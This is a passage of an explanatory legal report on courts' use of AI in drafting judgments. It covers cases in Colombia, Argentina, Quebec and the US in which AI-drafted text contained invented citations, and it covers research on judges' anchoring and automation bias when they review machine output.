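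The judge in *Crinion v. IG Markets* (2013) went further, taking about 94 percent of the words in his judgment from the closing submissions of the winning side's lawyer. The English Court of Appeal strongly disapproved, and Sir Stephen Sedley, one of its members, stressed that a judgment has to explain to the losers why they lost. The court still dismissed the appeal because the judge's additions and changes satisfied it that he had considered the defendants' case and made up his own mind.

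In *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital* (2013), a case about a baby who suffered brain damage at birth, the trial judge had taken 321 of his 368 paragraphs almost word for word from the family's submissions. The Supreme Court of Canada held that copying does not by itself invalidate a judgment. Courts presume that judges act with integrity and impartiality. The losing side can rebut that presumption only by showing that a reasonable person who knew all the circumstances would conclude that the judge had not considered the issues and decided them independently. The hospital's side could not show this, partly because the judge had rejected some of the family's arguments.

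None of these courts treated who wrote the words as decisive, which favors judges who use AI. A chatbot also has no client in the case, so its draft should be less partisan than a winning lawyer's. But an appeal court can compare a lawyer's submissions with the judgment to see what the judge changed, and in *Anderson* and *Crinion* those changes helped save the judgment. A chatbot's draft normally isn't in the court file, so a judge who edited it heavily will struggle to prove it, and a judge who edited nothing won't be found out unless the text contains some sign of AI.

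### Colombia's T-323: ChatGPT's answers among the reasons

In Colombia, the judge announced that he was using AI. The case began with a boy with autism, whose health insurer charged fees for his therapy. His mother brought a *tutela*, a fast court action to protect fundamental rights. She won before a municipal judge in December 2022, the insurer appealed, and on 30 January 2023 a circuit judge upheld the ruling. After giving conventional reasons, he wrote that he would use AI to "extend the arguments of the decision adopted," and copied in four questions to ChatGPT 3.5 with its answers:

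- Is a minor with autism exempt from these fees?
- Should courts grant a *tutela* in such cases?
- Is charging the fee a barrier to health care?
- Has the Constitutional Court ruled favorably in similar cases?

ChatGPT broadly agreed each time, though it added to the second answer that every case is unique. It attributed the exemption to a 2015 law. When the Constitutional Court later dealt with the fees, it relied on two other laws and a decree. ChatGPT also said the court had ruled favorably in similar cases, but did not name any.

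The Corte Constitucional de Colombia's *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024) considered whether a judge or ChatGPT had decided the appeal. The court found that ChatGPT had not replaced the judge, because he had identified the law, found a precedent and resolved the case before consulting it. The ruling was therefore valid, although the court enlarged the transport order in the boy's favor. It also found that the judge had not fully met the requirements of transparency and responsibility. He had disclosed his questions and the answers, but this was only part of the required explanation, and some of ChatGPT's information was inaccurate.

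This resembles the second reading of *Loomis*, under which a judge may use a risk score if the other reasons support the sentence without it. Without ChatGPT's answers, the Colombian judgment still explains why the boy should not pay. However, the court inferred the order of the judge's thinking largely from the order of his paragraphs, and a judge can write paragraphs in any order. The judge testified that he had decided before consulting ChatGPT, but only when the Constitutional Court was reviewing his ruling. Judge Horne's assurance that the risk score had made no difference also came after a challenge. The Colombian judge also asked ChatGPT whether courts should grant a *tutela*, which is an odd question if he had already decided to grant one.

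The Consejo Superior de la Judicatura's guide would now bar him from asking that question, because judges may put only descriptive questions to general-purpose tools, not questions about how to resolve a case. AI may not replace the judge in interpreting facts, weighing evidence, giving reasons or deciding, and a decision that AI makes without a judge's own assessment is invalid. A judge who uses AI must also tell the parties, explain how the tool works and why it was necessary, and identify the data used and their place in the decision. This explanation could easily take longer than the research when the judge has asked only four short questions. The court warned that unspecialized tools may add to judges' work and produce superfluous arguments, as ChatGPT did here.

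In a later Colombian case, defense lawyers in a trial for sexual offenses found a draft conviction in the digital case file before closing arguments, according to El Cronista's *Corte Suprema pone freno a una escandalosa sentencia hecha con inteligencia artificial*. The draft assessed the evidence, imposed 18 years in prison and showed signs of AI use. The country's Supreme Court upheld the defendant's rights to due process and an impartial trial. The draft would have raised the same doubt about impartiality if the judge had written it without AI.

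### Chubut: a leftover line in a conviction

On 4 June 2025 a judge in the Argentine town of Esquel sentenced a man to two and a half years in prison for breaking into an apartment and taking 2,000 pesos and 400 US dollars. The defense appealed over the evidence. The appeal judges found a line in the judgment that the defense had not mentioned: "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste."

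Point IV rejected the defense's objections to the two most important pieces of evidence. These were security camera recordings and an expert's comparison of the man and car in them with the defendant and a car police had seized from his home.

In *PROVINCIA DEL CHUBUT c/ P.R.A* (2025), three appeal judges of the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel annulled the conviction on their own initiative and ordered a new trial before a different judge. One of them, Carina Estefanía, thought the trial judge had probably delegated the decision and had at the very least failed to supervise the software. She had found no earlier case of a judge using a chatbot to develop reasons. The closest was the flawed opinion by Judge Neals in New Jersey.

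Martín Zacchino accepted that the province's directives allow AI drafts, but he objected that nobody could tell whether the software had tidied the judge's prose or produced the legal solution, and that removing the citations had hidden where the arguments came from. Hernán Dal Verme added that the software might have had information about the defendant's earlier property convictions, which could have biased its analysis of the evidence.

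The trial judge in Esquel had announced the verdict orally before issuing his written reasons, so he, like the Colombian judge, could say that he had decided the case before using AI. But at that hearing he mentioned the defense's objections only briefly and did not explain why he rejected them. His only explanation was in the passage that AI had at least re-edited, whereas the Colombian judge's conventional reasons were complete without ChatGPT.

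The Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut overturned the annulment about five months later, on 13 March 2026, in *Provincia del Chubut c/ PAYALEF, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*. It sent the case to a new appeal panel to decide the defense's original complaints. The court held that an appeal court reviews the reasons a judge gives, not the tools used to produce them. It also held that deliberation is secret and that a judge need not list the materials used in it. The AI directives are binding, but breaking them does not void a judgment unless the breach substantially affects a constitutional guarantee or causes a party real harm.

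The highest court was right that the leftover line did not prove delegation. The word "re-edited" suggests that an earlier version existed, which the judge may have written himself. But the court's rule makes delegation almost impossible to prove, because judges do not have to disclose their exchanges with the chatbot, which would be the best evidence. A ban on delegation that no appeal court can enforce depends on disciplinary bodies, which would first have to learn of the problem.

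The defense may do better with an ordinary mistake in point IV, which described the camera recordings as played at the trial. Zacchino noted that the prosecution never played them. An appeal court can assess that error under the highest court's approach, regardless of who or what wrote the sentence.

Giammalva Bonfigli, in *Copiar y pegar*, compares the Esquel annulment with T-323 and finds that both courts relied on the principle of the natural judge, the right to a decision by a judge designated in advance by law. They reached different results from that principle. It seems to require that the judge make the decision, but it does not settle how much of the explanation must also be the judge's.

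### ARIHQ: an award without real authorities

In the Quebec case, the invented legal authorities were in an arbitrator's award. A care home operator, Osman, claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars from a public health authority for places that stood empty until the first resident arrived in 2022. The health authority refused to pay in 2021. Under the national agreement between the health ministry and the operators' association, Osman or the association had 90 days to send a written notice of dispute, but the notice arrived almost three years later. On 8 August 2025 the arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, dismissed the claim as too late.

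Justice Martin Sheehan of the Cour supérieure du Québec annulled the award on 22 April 2026. Jeanniot had cited an article that nobody could find, as well as three court judgments and an arbitration award that did not exist. The citation numbers of the three judgments led to unrelated cases. He cited no other authorities for his own analysis; the rest appeared in his summary of the parties' arguments. Sheehan concluded that Jeanniot had probably delegated his authority to AI and failed to review the result. The health authority argued that proving this required expert evidence, but Sheehan thought the missing authorities were proof enough.

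That inference is open to question. The false citations prove that Jeanniot did not check his authorities, but he might have decided the case himself after the hearing and then asked a chatbot for supporting law. Sheehan also held that the parties, who had chosen their arbitrator from a list of ten, were entitled to have that person write the decision. Researchers, clerks, translators and colleagues may help, provided the decision-maker keeps responsibility for the writing. On this view, an arbitrator who delegates the writing of the reasons breaks the agreed procedure even if he reached the result alone.

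The health authority also relied on *Haghshenas*, the ruling that an immigration decision's validity did not depend on whether an official had used AI. Sheehan replied that the evidence in that case showed the official had made the decision. The software, called Chinook, was an Excel-based tool for displaying information from applicants' files, and the immigration department says it does not use AI to make decisions. *Haghshenas* is therefore much weaker support for the idea that only the outcome matters.

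The award would have survived if Jeanniot's only mistake had been to misunderstand the law. Quebec courts do not annul awards for legal errors, so Sheehan rejected a separate argument that the 90-day limit was illegal. The difference makes sense if parties to an arbitration accept the risk that their arbitrator will get the law wrong, but not the risk that the arbitrator will leave the work to something else.

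Sheehan also had to consider whether the breach affected the result. He thought it probably had, because checking the citations might have made Jeanniot reconsider. This is plausible, since another arbitrator had reached the opposite result on the same question. But Sheehan also cited a 2012 Court of Appeal decision that upheld a 120-day notice requirement in a construction contract. If Jeanniot had looked for real cases, he might have found that one and dismissed the claim anyway.

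The ruling is narrower than some reactions to it. *Don't use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision* (Blake, 2026) gives that advice as a general rule, but Sheehan wrote that not every award with wrong references or AI drafting should be overturned, for example if the use was minimal or concerned a minor issue. He also left open whether a court judgment free of errors could survive an ordinary appeal despite such a breach.

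### One draft, several tests

Suppose the judge in the roof case decides for the homeowner, has a chatbot write all the reasons from a one-line instruction, skims them and signs. Every authority cited is real, and the judge later admits how the reasons were written.

| Ruling | What the court would ask | Likely result for the judgment |
|---|---|---|
| *Anderson* | Are the findings clearly erroneous? | It stands if the evidence supports them |
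| *Crinion* | Does the judgment show that the judge considered both sides' cases? | Doubtful, because the judge changed nothing |
| *Cojocaru* | Would a reasonable, informed person conclude that the judge did not decide independently? | Uncertain, though the admission helps the builder |
| T-323 | Had the judge already decided and given reasons without AI? | Probably invalid, because all the reasons came from AI |
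| Chubut's highest court | Are the stated reasons adequate, and did the builder suffer real harm? | It probably stands |
| *ARIHQ*, if this were an arbitration | Did the decision-maker hand over the writing, and did that probably affect the result? | A breach, but the effect is harder to show with real authorities |

The admission makes this an unusually easy case for the builder. Without it, *Cojocaru*'s presumption of integrity would probably protect the judgment, and the other courts might never learn that a chatbot had written it.

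### Drafting tools that courts run

A court that runs its own drafting tool can restrict what the tool drafts and record how it is used. Brazil's Supreme Court introduced such a tool, MARIA, in December 2024. It drafts summaries of the justices' opinions and, in some appeals, the report that sets out the history of the case. It also produces a first analysis of complaints that other courts or authorities have disobeyed the Supreme Court's rulings. The court's staff and justices must review everything it produces.

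Drafting the report is close to what Quebec allows, since that part is descriptive. Analyzing a complaint is much closer to the decision, because a reader may then read the file with the software's analysis already in mind. MARIA therefore does more than the agents in Quebec's pilot, which were not meant to draft any part of a judgment, but less than the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator, which drafts the whole award.

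Brazil's National Council of Justice sets the rules for the country's courts, except the Supreme Court. Its Resolution 615 lets judges choose whether to mention in a decision that generative AI helped draft it, but the court's internal system must automatically record the use for statistics, monitoring and possible audits. In Esquel, such a record would have confirmed that the judge had used AI, so no one would have had to rely on a leftover line. Determining whether the software had tidied his reasoning or supplied it would also require the prompt and the draft.

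Colombia's Constitutional Court encouraged the judiciary to develop its own platform, specialized in Colombian law, partly so that judges would know where its data came from. Such a platform could also store each AI draft under seal. An appeal court with good reason to suspect delegation could then compare the draft with the final judgment, much as the court in *Crinion* compared the judgment with a lawyer's submissions. In Chubut, though, even a sealed draft would probably count as part of the judge's secret deliberation.

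## Personal responsibility and the duty to verify

Courts disagree about how much of a judgment AI may draft, but they agree that the judge is responsible for any false statement in it, whoever or whatever wrote it. Their guidance documents also give judges a duty to verify, which means checking AI output against a reliable source before relying on it. The documents are much less clear about the consequences for a judge who fails to do this.

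### What the clauses add

Judges already had to get the law and the record right and supervise the people who help them, so a clause about AI adds something only if it makes those duties more specific.

Under the 2025 guidance of the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, English judges are "personally responsible for material which is produced in their name," as they were before AI. The surrounding instructions are more useful because they require any information from an AI tool to be checked before anyone relies on it, and tell judges to discuss AI with clerks and other staff who use it. The guidance doesn't specify who must do the checking, so a judge could reasonably leave it to a clerk.

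The position statement of October 2026 is stricter. According to Rose, it requires "the responsible judicial office holder" to review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work. Read literally, this requirement means that a clerk's check is no longer enough and that the judge must approve a list of hearing dates as well as an analysis of the evidence. But the statement is addressed to the senior judges who oversee the adoption of AI, and the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary says it complements the 2025 guidance without overlapping with it, so it is unclear whether a judge who lets a clerk check citations is breaking a rule.

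Quebec's guidelines make judges responsible for the accuracy of every fact, quotation and authority they cite, whether or not it came from AI. "No error can be attributed to the tool used," they state, as CFJC Today reports. This makes sense as a rule about blame, even though a chatbot that invents a case has caused an error, because the guidelines also note that AI is not subject to any form of accountability.

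The US federal courts' interim guidance spreads responsibility more widely. It recommends that users independently verify all AI output. It also reminds judges, staff and "those who approve the use of AI" that they are accountable for work done with it, according to the Administrative Office of the United States Courts. A court official who approved an unreliable research tool would share responsibility, at least formally.

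| Document | Who must check | What they must check | Who is accountable |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, 2025 | Not specified | Any information from an AI tool | The judge |
| England, 2026 | The judge | Every AI output used in judicial work | The judge |
| Quebec, 2026 | The judge | All AI-generated material | The judge, who may not blame the tool |
| US federal courts, 2025 | Whoever uses the tool | All AI-generated content | Judges, other users and people who approve AI use |

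The federal guidance came out on 31 July 2025, too late for two orders that prompted a Senate inquiry.

### The orders of Judges Neals and Wingate

On 30 June 2025, Judge Julien Neals refused to dismiss a lawsuit in which investors accused CorMedix, a drug company, of misleading them. Three weeks later, the defense lawyers sent him a list of mistakes in his opinion. In a letter to Neals, Grassley (2025) sorted them into three kinds: remarks attributed to the defendants that they said they had never made, quotations that did not appear in the decisions cited, and cases whose outcomes the opinion misstated.

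Neals (2025) explained in a letter of 20 October that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without telling anyone. This broke both the law school's policy and Neals's own ban on generative AI in research and drafting. He had only stated that ban orally, and has since put it in writing. He also strengthened his system for reviewing opinions, which normally involves several rounds and a citation check. The original opinion had skipped that review because his chambers put an early draft on the docket (the court's public file) by mistake. In late August he issued a corrected opinion that again refused to dismiss the suit, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*.

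A written ban is easier to enforce than an oral one, but an intern who breaks either has a reason to hide it. The people reviewing the draft won't know that it needs special care, so they have to check every draft as if a chatbot might have written it.

The other order came from Mississippi, where teachers, students and others had challenged House Bill 1193, a new state law that limits diversity, equity and inclusion programs at public schools and universities. On 20 July 2025 Judge Henry Wingate temporarily barred the state from enforcing it. Robinson (2026) lists the errors in his order in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*. Eleven of the people and organizations the order named as plaintiffs had never been parties to the case. The order also attributed four phrases to the law that do not appear in it, including "critical race theory,"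 and cited declarations from four people who do not appear in the record. The state's lawyers pointed out errors two days after the order, and the court replaced it the next day.

Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant" to gather public information from the docket. This sounds like summarizing, which many guidance documents permit, but a faithful summary of the docket would have named the real plaintiffs. Wingate, too, said that an early draft had reached the docket without the usual review, which he called "a lapse in human oversight." A second law clerk in his chambers must now independently review every draft before he receives it. Staff also print every cited case from Westlaw, a legal database, and attach it to the final draft.

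The two letters were written a day apart and share some wording, including the sentence "It was a draft that should have never been docketed," so they may not be entirely independent accounts. Neither judge explained who had posted the draft or whether he had read it, the facts most relevant to a judge's personal responsibility.

Both judges also removed the faulty text from public view so that nobody would cite it. Grassley had asked them to restore the originals, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. Wingate refused. Neals at least acknowledged the withdrawn draft in a footnote to his final opinion. A court could instead keep a flawed order public and mark every page "withdrawn" so that nobody relies on it.

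### Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch

Wingate later issued a preliminary injunction blocking the Mississippi law while the case continued. On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Mississippi, Louisiana and Texas, vacated the injunction and ordered the chief judge of Wingate's district to reassign the case to another judge.

The release of an unreviewed draft explains the errors in the first order but not those in its replacement. Arrington (2026) reports in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* that the corrected version still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, which does not exist. The court issued that version after the state had listed other errors, so it had good reason to check the rest. The news site Mississippi Today questioned the citation that month, but Wingate did not mention it in his letter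 to the Administrative Office three months later.

Writing for the appeals court, Judge Jerry Smith called the proceedings "a botch job, to say the least." He also objected to how Wingate had handled the correction. Wingate had backdated the replacement order to 20 July and issued it without explanation. When the state asked him to restore the original to the docket, he refused and called the mistakes "clerical." The panel could read the original only because the state had attached a copy to a motion. Wingate, however, wrote that a docket entry recorded the replacement, and that by "clerical" he meant a failure to confirm information rather than an error of legal reasoning. Both accounts of the docket could be right if the entry recorded that the order had changed but not why.

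The ruling rested on both the AI errors and the majority's view that Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedents. All three judges agreed to vacate the injunction and reassign the case, but Judge Catharina Haynes joined only the final paragraph, which orders those steps, so only two judges supported Smith's criticisms. The panel did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

At the hearing, one of the judges asked whether the panel could be confident that made-up citations had not swayed Wingate, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*. In *Cojocaru*, Canada's Supreme Court took nearly the reverse approach, presuming that the trial judge had decided independently and leaving the hospital to prove otherwise. The judge's question at the hearing suggests that a judge who cites invented authorities may lose the benefit of the doubt, though it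 isn't a rule of law.

The Fifth Circuit has two tests for reassigning a case, and the panel found that Wingate's case met both. The first depends mainly on whether the judge could put earlier views aside and whether a new judge would preserve the appearance of justice without too much wasted work. The second depends on whether an objective observer might question the judge's impartiality. Both tests are meant to protect the parties' right to a fair hearing, not to punish the judge, so a judge who made equally bad mistakes but seemed open to correction might well have kept the case.

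Smith also wrote that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent," had ignored and manipulated the law. Under Quebec's clause, a judge could not shift the blame to an AI tool in this way. If Smith meant the later injunction, the remark also goes beyond the evidence, because Wingate had admitted only that a clerk used Perplexity on the early draft of the first order.

### What a responsible judge can face

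When the two rulings came to light, The Washington Times (2025) reported "tough questions" about how officials with lifetime appointments can be held accountable. The answers depend on what "responsible" means.

| Meaning of "responsible" | Can it happen to a US federal judge? | What happened to Neals and Wingate |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining the error | Yes, but usually by choice | Both explained after Grassley asked |
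| Having the decision withdrawn or overturned | Yes | Neals withdrew his opinion; the Fifth Circuit vacated Wingate's injunction |
| Losing the case to another judge | Yes, though rarely | Wingate lost the case |
| Facing discipline | Yes, in separate proceedings | The Fifth Circuit imposed no sanction on Wingate |
| Paying damages | Almost never | Neither paid any |

Much of the harm from a judge's error falls on the parties. The Mississippi plaintiffs lost their injunction, and the state can enforce the law against them again while a new judge takes over. That injunction, which did not survive appeal, had kept the state from enforcing the law for more than a year. CorMedix's lawyers had to find the mistakes in Neals's opinion and then got the same result.

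The Judicial Conduct and Disability Act of 1980 governs the discipline of federal judges. Anyone can file a complaint, and the chief judge of a circuit can also start one. A special committee may then investigate, and the circuit's judicial council can reprimand the judge or temporarily stop assigning them new cases, but it cannot remove them. Most of this happens in private. The Judicial Council of the Fifth Circuit (2026) released papers from one case, unrelated to AI, three days before *Fitch*, but only after the judge had sent confidential material to the press. The lack of news about complaints against Neals or Wingate therefore doesn't prove there were none.

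The Act also allows a chief judge to dismiss any complaint that directly concerns the merits of a ruling. A complaint that Wingate misread a precedent would probably fail for that reason, but one that his chambers posted an unreviewed order might survive, since it concerns how he runs his office. However, the committee that investigated the Atlanta judge found no misconduct in the supervision of clerks, even after six of them said the judge rarely changed their drafts. The case against Wingate would be weaker because it would involve only one unreviewed draft.

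### Judicial immunity

A litigant who loses money because of a false citation in an order can almost never recover it from the judge. American judges are immune from claims for damages over their judicial acts, even malicious ones, unless they acted with no jurisdiction at all. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), an Indiana judge had approved a mother's request to have her 15-year-old daughter sterilized. He held no hearing and appointed nobody to represent the girl, who was told she was having her appendix removed. She later learned the truth and sued, but the US Supreme Court held that the judge was immune. Immunity that broad also covers a judge who signs an order without checking the citations.

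Judicial immunity does not cover administrative acts. In *Forrester v. White* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a judge could be sued for dismissing a probation officer. But issuing an order is the clearest example of a judicial act, so this exception does not apply to complaints about what an order contains.

English law is similar. In *Sirros v Moore* (1975), the Court of Appeal held that a judge who had unlawfully ordered a man's detention was immune, because he had acted as a judge and honestly believed he had the power. The English guidance therefore does not expose judges to personal liability by making them "personally responsible."

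The usual justification for judicial immunity is that almost every case has a loser with a motive to sue the judge. A judge who feared those lawsuits might favor the party more likely to bring one. Litigants can appeal instead, but an appeal corrects an order without compensating anyone for the time it was in force.

Lawyers have no such protection from penalties. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer to Pay $2,500 in Sanctions Over AI-Written Brief* (2026) reports that the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer in February 2026 for filing a reply brief that AI had largely written and she had not verified. Chief Judge Elrod wrote the opinion in that case, *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, for a panel that included Smith. Eight months later, Smith wrote *Fitch* and imposed no penalty on Wingate. Grassley has argued that judges should be held to a higher standard than lawyers because their rulings bind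 people.

The contrast is less unfair than it looks. An appeal is not a disciplinary proceeding, and appeals judges would have dangerous power over trial judges if they could fine them for bad opinions. For a judge with 41 years on the federal bench, losing a prominent case in a published opinion may hurt more than a $2,500 fine.

The difference between what lawyers and judges have to explain is harder to justify. A court can order a lawyer to show how a false citation got into a brief. Judges Wingate and Neals explained themselves only after a senator inquired, and senators will not inquire about every faulty order. A court rule could require judges who correct an order to state on the docket what was wrong and how it happened. This would give the responsibility clauses some force without weakening judicial immunity.

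### False cases from a party, and suspected use of AI

A judge can also sign AI output without knowing it. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, decided by the Georgia Court of Appeals on 30 June 2025, a wife had asked a trial court to set aside her divorce because her husband had not properly notified her of the proceedings. The trial judge refused in an order that relied on two nonexistent cases. The husband's lawyer appeared to have written the order for the judge to sign, a common practice in American trial courts.

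On appeal, the wife pointed out the false cases. The husband's lawyer answered with a brief containing 11 more citations that were invented or irrelevant. The appeals court vacated the order, sent the case back for a new hearing and fined the lawyer $2,500. It inferred from the errors that the lawyer had probably used generative AI.

Nothing suggests that the trial judge used AI. A duty to verify "AI output" would not have helped, because the judge had no reason to think the proposed order contained any. Broader clauses do cover the case. The English guidance applies to material "produced in their name," which includes the order, and Quebec's guidelines make a judge answerable for every authority cited, whatever its source. The safest rule for a judge is therefore to check every citation in any text someone else drafted.

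*Shahid* is also a reason for caution about the Quebec decision with invented cases that La Presse reported in March 2026. Invented cases are good evidence that someone used a chatbot, but much weaker evidence of who used it. The Quebec judge was only suspected of using generative AI, and the false cases could have come from a party's submissions, as they did in Georgia. In *ARIHQ*, by contrast, a court examined the evidence and concluded that the arbitrator had probably delegated his authority to AI, and Neals and Wingate admitted that AI had been used in their chambers.

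A judge's use of AI can attract suspicion even without a false citation. In February 2026, in an appeal from a ruling by Judge Xavier Rodriguez, Judge Edith Jones of the Fifth Circuit noted in a footnote that Rodriguez had told the Wall Street Journal about using AI in a case on Texas election law. She wrote that whether it was this case "is uncertain," according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026). She also warned against letting AI replace legal judgment. Legal Tech Monitor's *A Curious Footnote Misses the Point on Judicial Use of AI* (2026) replied that the interview showed Rodriguez using AI wisely and responsibly. Either way, the footnote gives other judges a reason to keep quiet about AI, which makes errors harder to trace.

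### What verification takes

Suppose a chatbot drafts two sentences about the leaking roof. The first is "The homeowner may recover the full cost of a new roof," with a case cited in support. The second is "The builder bought eight rolls of waterproof sheeting for a roof that needed ten, so he left part of it uncovered." Several things could be wrong with these sentences.

| Possible error | How the judge could find it | When the check is finished |
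|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Search a legal database | After one search |
| The case exists but decided something else | Read the case | After reading it |
| The builder bought ten rolls | Look at the invoice | After reading one page |
| A later case limits owners to the cost of repairs | Search for other cases on the point | Never with complete certainty |
| The builder had two rolls left over from another job | Think of other explanations and return to the evidence | When no other explanation seems plausible |

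A judge can verify a citation quickly because it identifies the source to check. An omission, such as one in a summary, leaves the judge with nowhere to start. If an hour's search finds no contrary case, there may be none, or the search may have used the wrong words. In the sentence about the sheeting, the invoice confirms the purchase and the figures, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. To verify that conclusion, the judge has to redo the reasoning, which takes about as long as doing it without the chatbot.

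Checks also take longer the more they are meant to prove. If a draft cites 20 cases and each search takes a minute, a clerk can confirm in 20 minutes that they all exist. If reading the relevant part of each case takes 15 minutes, confirming that they support the draft takes five hours. A clerk who did either check could truthfully report having "verified the citations."

Anyone could have found most of the known errors in the Neals, Wingate and Georgia orders by comparing the text with the docket, the statute or a legal database, and opposing lawyers did find many of them that way. Such errors are not necessarily the most common, because a weak inference in a well-written order looks like ordinary judicial reasoning, and the losing side may appeal against it without suspecting that software supplied it.

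Wingate's new requirement to print cited cases is well suited to catching invented ones, because a case that does not exist cannot be printed. It might have caught *Cousins*. But most of the errors in his first order were about people and documents, and printed cases would not show that 11 of the people named as plaintiffs had never sued. The second clerk could find that by checking the record. Neither precaution requires anyone to look for a case that the draft left out.

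Software can do some of the easier checking. Both judges mentioned that their citation-checking tools contain AI, and that their clerks verify the tools' work. Read literally, the English position statement would require the judge to verify that work personally, along with every other AI output. This would take up the judge's time with searches a clerk can do just as well. It would make more sense to let clerks confirm that the cases exist and the quotations match, and to require the judge to test the inferences, which are the part of the draft closest to the decision.

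## How well judges check what a machine proposes

The duty to verify protects the parties only if judges notice errors when they check. Courts that allow AI summaries, drafts or recommendations mostly assume that judges will, and treat a judge who has reviewed the output as the person who decided. Researchers have tested parts of that assumption on judges, law students and people in other jobs. No published experiment appears to have run the most direct test, which would be to give judges AI-drafted reasons containing known errors and count how many they catch.

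### Bias, anchoring and good advice

Suppose the judge in the leaking roof case has read the evidence and would award $20,000 for repairs. A chatbot then proposes $40,000, and the judge settles on $30,000. The change could reflect automation bias, anchoring or a sensible use of advice.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The judge would show this bias by raising the award despite two builders' quotes in the file for about $20,000. Missing a problem because the software did not flag it is also automation bias.

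Anchoring, the influence of a first figure on later estimates, doesn't require trust in the source. A judge may think a chatbot's proposed award of $40,000 is absurd and still award more than if the chatbot had proposed nothing.

But the judge may be right to move toward the chatbot's figure. If the two estimate repair costs equally well and from different information, the midpoint of their estimates will on average be more accurate than either one alone.

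Psychologists measure how far people move with the "weight of advice":

weight of advice = (final figure − first figure) ÷ (advice − first figure)

The judge moved $10,000 out of a possible $20,000, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people gave advice a weight of about 0.3 on average, although 0.5 is generally rational when the advice is independent and well intentioned. A weight of 0.5 therefore doesn't prove bias, and researchers need to know more about the advice to tell the explanations apart.

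| Explanation | What researchers must know | What they look for |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | That the output was wrong | Mistakes that people without the tool avoid |
| Anchoring | That the number carried no information | Higher answers after a high number than after a low one |
| Justified reliance | How often the tool and the person are right | Better accuracy overall with the tool |

### Numbers that judges should have ignored

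The evidence is clearest for anchoring, because a researcher can show judges a number that everyone knows is meaningless. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) did this with German legal professionals in *Playing dice with criminal sentences*. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) describes two of their experiments.

In one experiment, judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience read the file of a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. They then saw a prosecutor's demand of either three or nine months on probation, with a clear statement that the number was random. Those who saw the higher number gave longer sentences.

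In the other, junior lawyers produced the prosecutor's demand by rolling dice, which the researchers had loaded to give three or nine. Although 79 percent of the lawyers called the number irrelevant to their decision, it influenced them. The Decision Lab's *Does Anchoring Work In The Courtroom?* puts the average sentence at about five after the low roll and eight after the high one. It gives the unit as years, but the sentences ranged from one to twelve months. A six-month difference in the demand therefore moved the average sentence by about three months.

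Larger numbers have larger effects. *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes an experiment in which a computer science student played the prosecutor and demanded a sentence of either 12 or 34 months. The judges' sentences differed by almost eight months, more than a third of the gap between the demands. Englich reports that experience made judges more confident but did not reduce the effect. *Anchoring’s Absurd Influence on Judging* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2026) found that even a street address influenced the numerical judgments of 563 judges.

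These results matter for any AI output that contains a criminal sentence, a sum of money or a percentage of blame. A judge who checks the chatbot's reasoning and rejects it may still be influenced by its figure, and verification won't reveal this because the judge has accepted nothing false.

The experiments probably overstate the danger in some cases. The participants decided fictitious cases on paper, and the law left them a wide choice. Judges who read the shoplifting file chose anything from acquittal to 15 months in prison. An anchor can shift a decision much less when a statute fixes the amount. In a real courtroom, the other side can also propose a figure. According to a meta-analysis that Palo Alto University summarizes, such counteranchors help to some extent but don't substantially reduce the first number's effect. The same analysis found weaker anchoring in criminal cases than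 in civil ones and, unlike Englich's experiments, some sign that expertise makes a difference.

### Risk scores in real courts

Studies of risk scores are more reassuring, at least about automation bias. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the first randomized trial in a working court, in which Imai, Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the Public Safety Assessment across 1,891 cases. The assessment is a score that helps judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. Judges who received it followed its recommendation 70 percent of the time. Their errors about who would reoffend did not differ significantly from those in cases without it.

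The 70 percent agreement rate doesn't by itself show heavy reliance, because judges who never saw the recommendation might have agreed with it nearly as often. The comparison with the control group is more informative, and it suggests that the score had little effect on decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that the recommendations alone would have produced more errors than the judges did, including more people wrongly treated as dangerous, so judges who rejected a recommendation were often right to do so.

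Overrides are not always improvements, however. Stevenson and Doleac studied a sentencing tool in Virginia and found that judges departed from it partly according to the offender's age, job, marital status and race. The first three were associated with more lenient sentences, but Black offenders received longer ones. Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges and found that some did better than the algorithm they overrode. Those judges were less likely to release people charged with violence against an adult. Judges who did worse tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although an address is a weak predictor of future misconduct.

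An override shows that a judge used their own judgment, but not that the judgment was good. A court that treated a high override rate as proof of careful review would reward judges who override badly as well as those who override well.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no evidence of over-reliance in this research, and in Virginia the tool's influence declined over time. That is a fair reading for risk scores, but it may not hold for drafted judgments, which also supply the reasons for the decision. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models the possibility that judges respond differently to advice they see constantly. If they do, a trial that shows judges the score in half their cases may not predict how they respond when they see it in all of them.

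### Default judgments in Los Angeles

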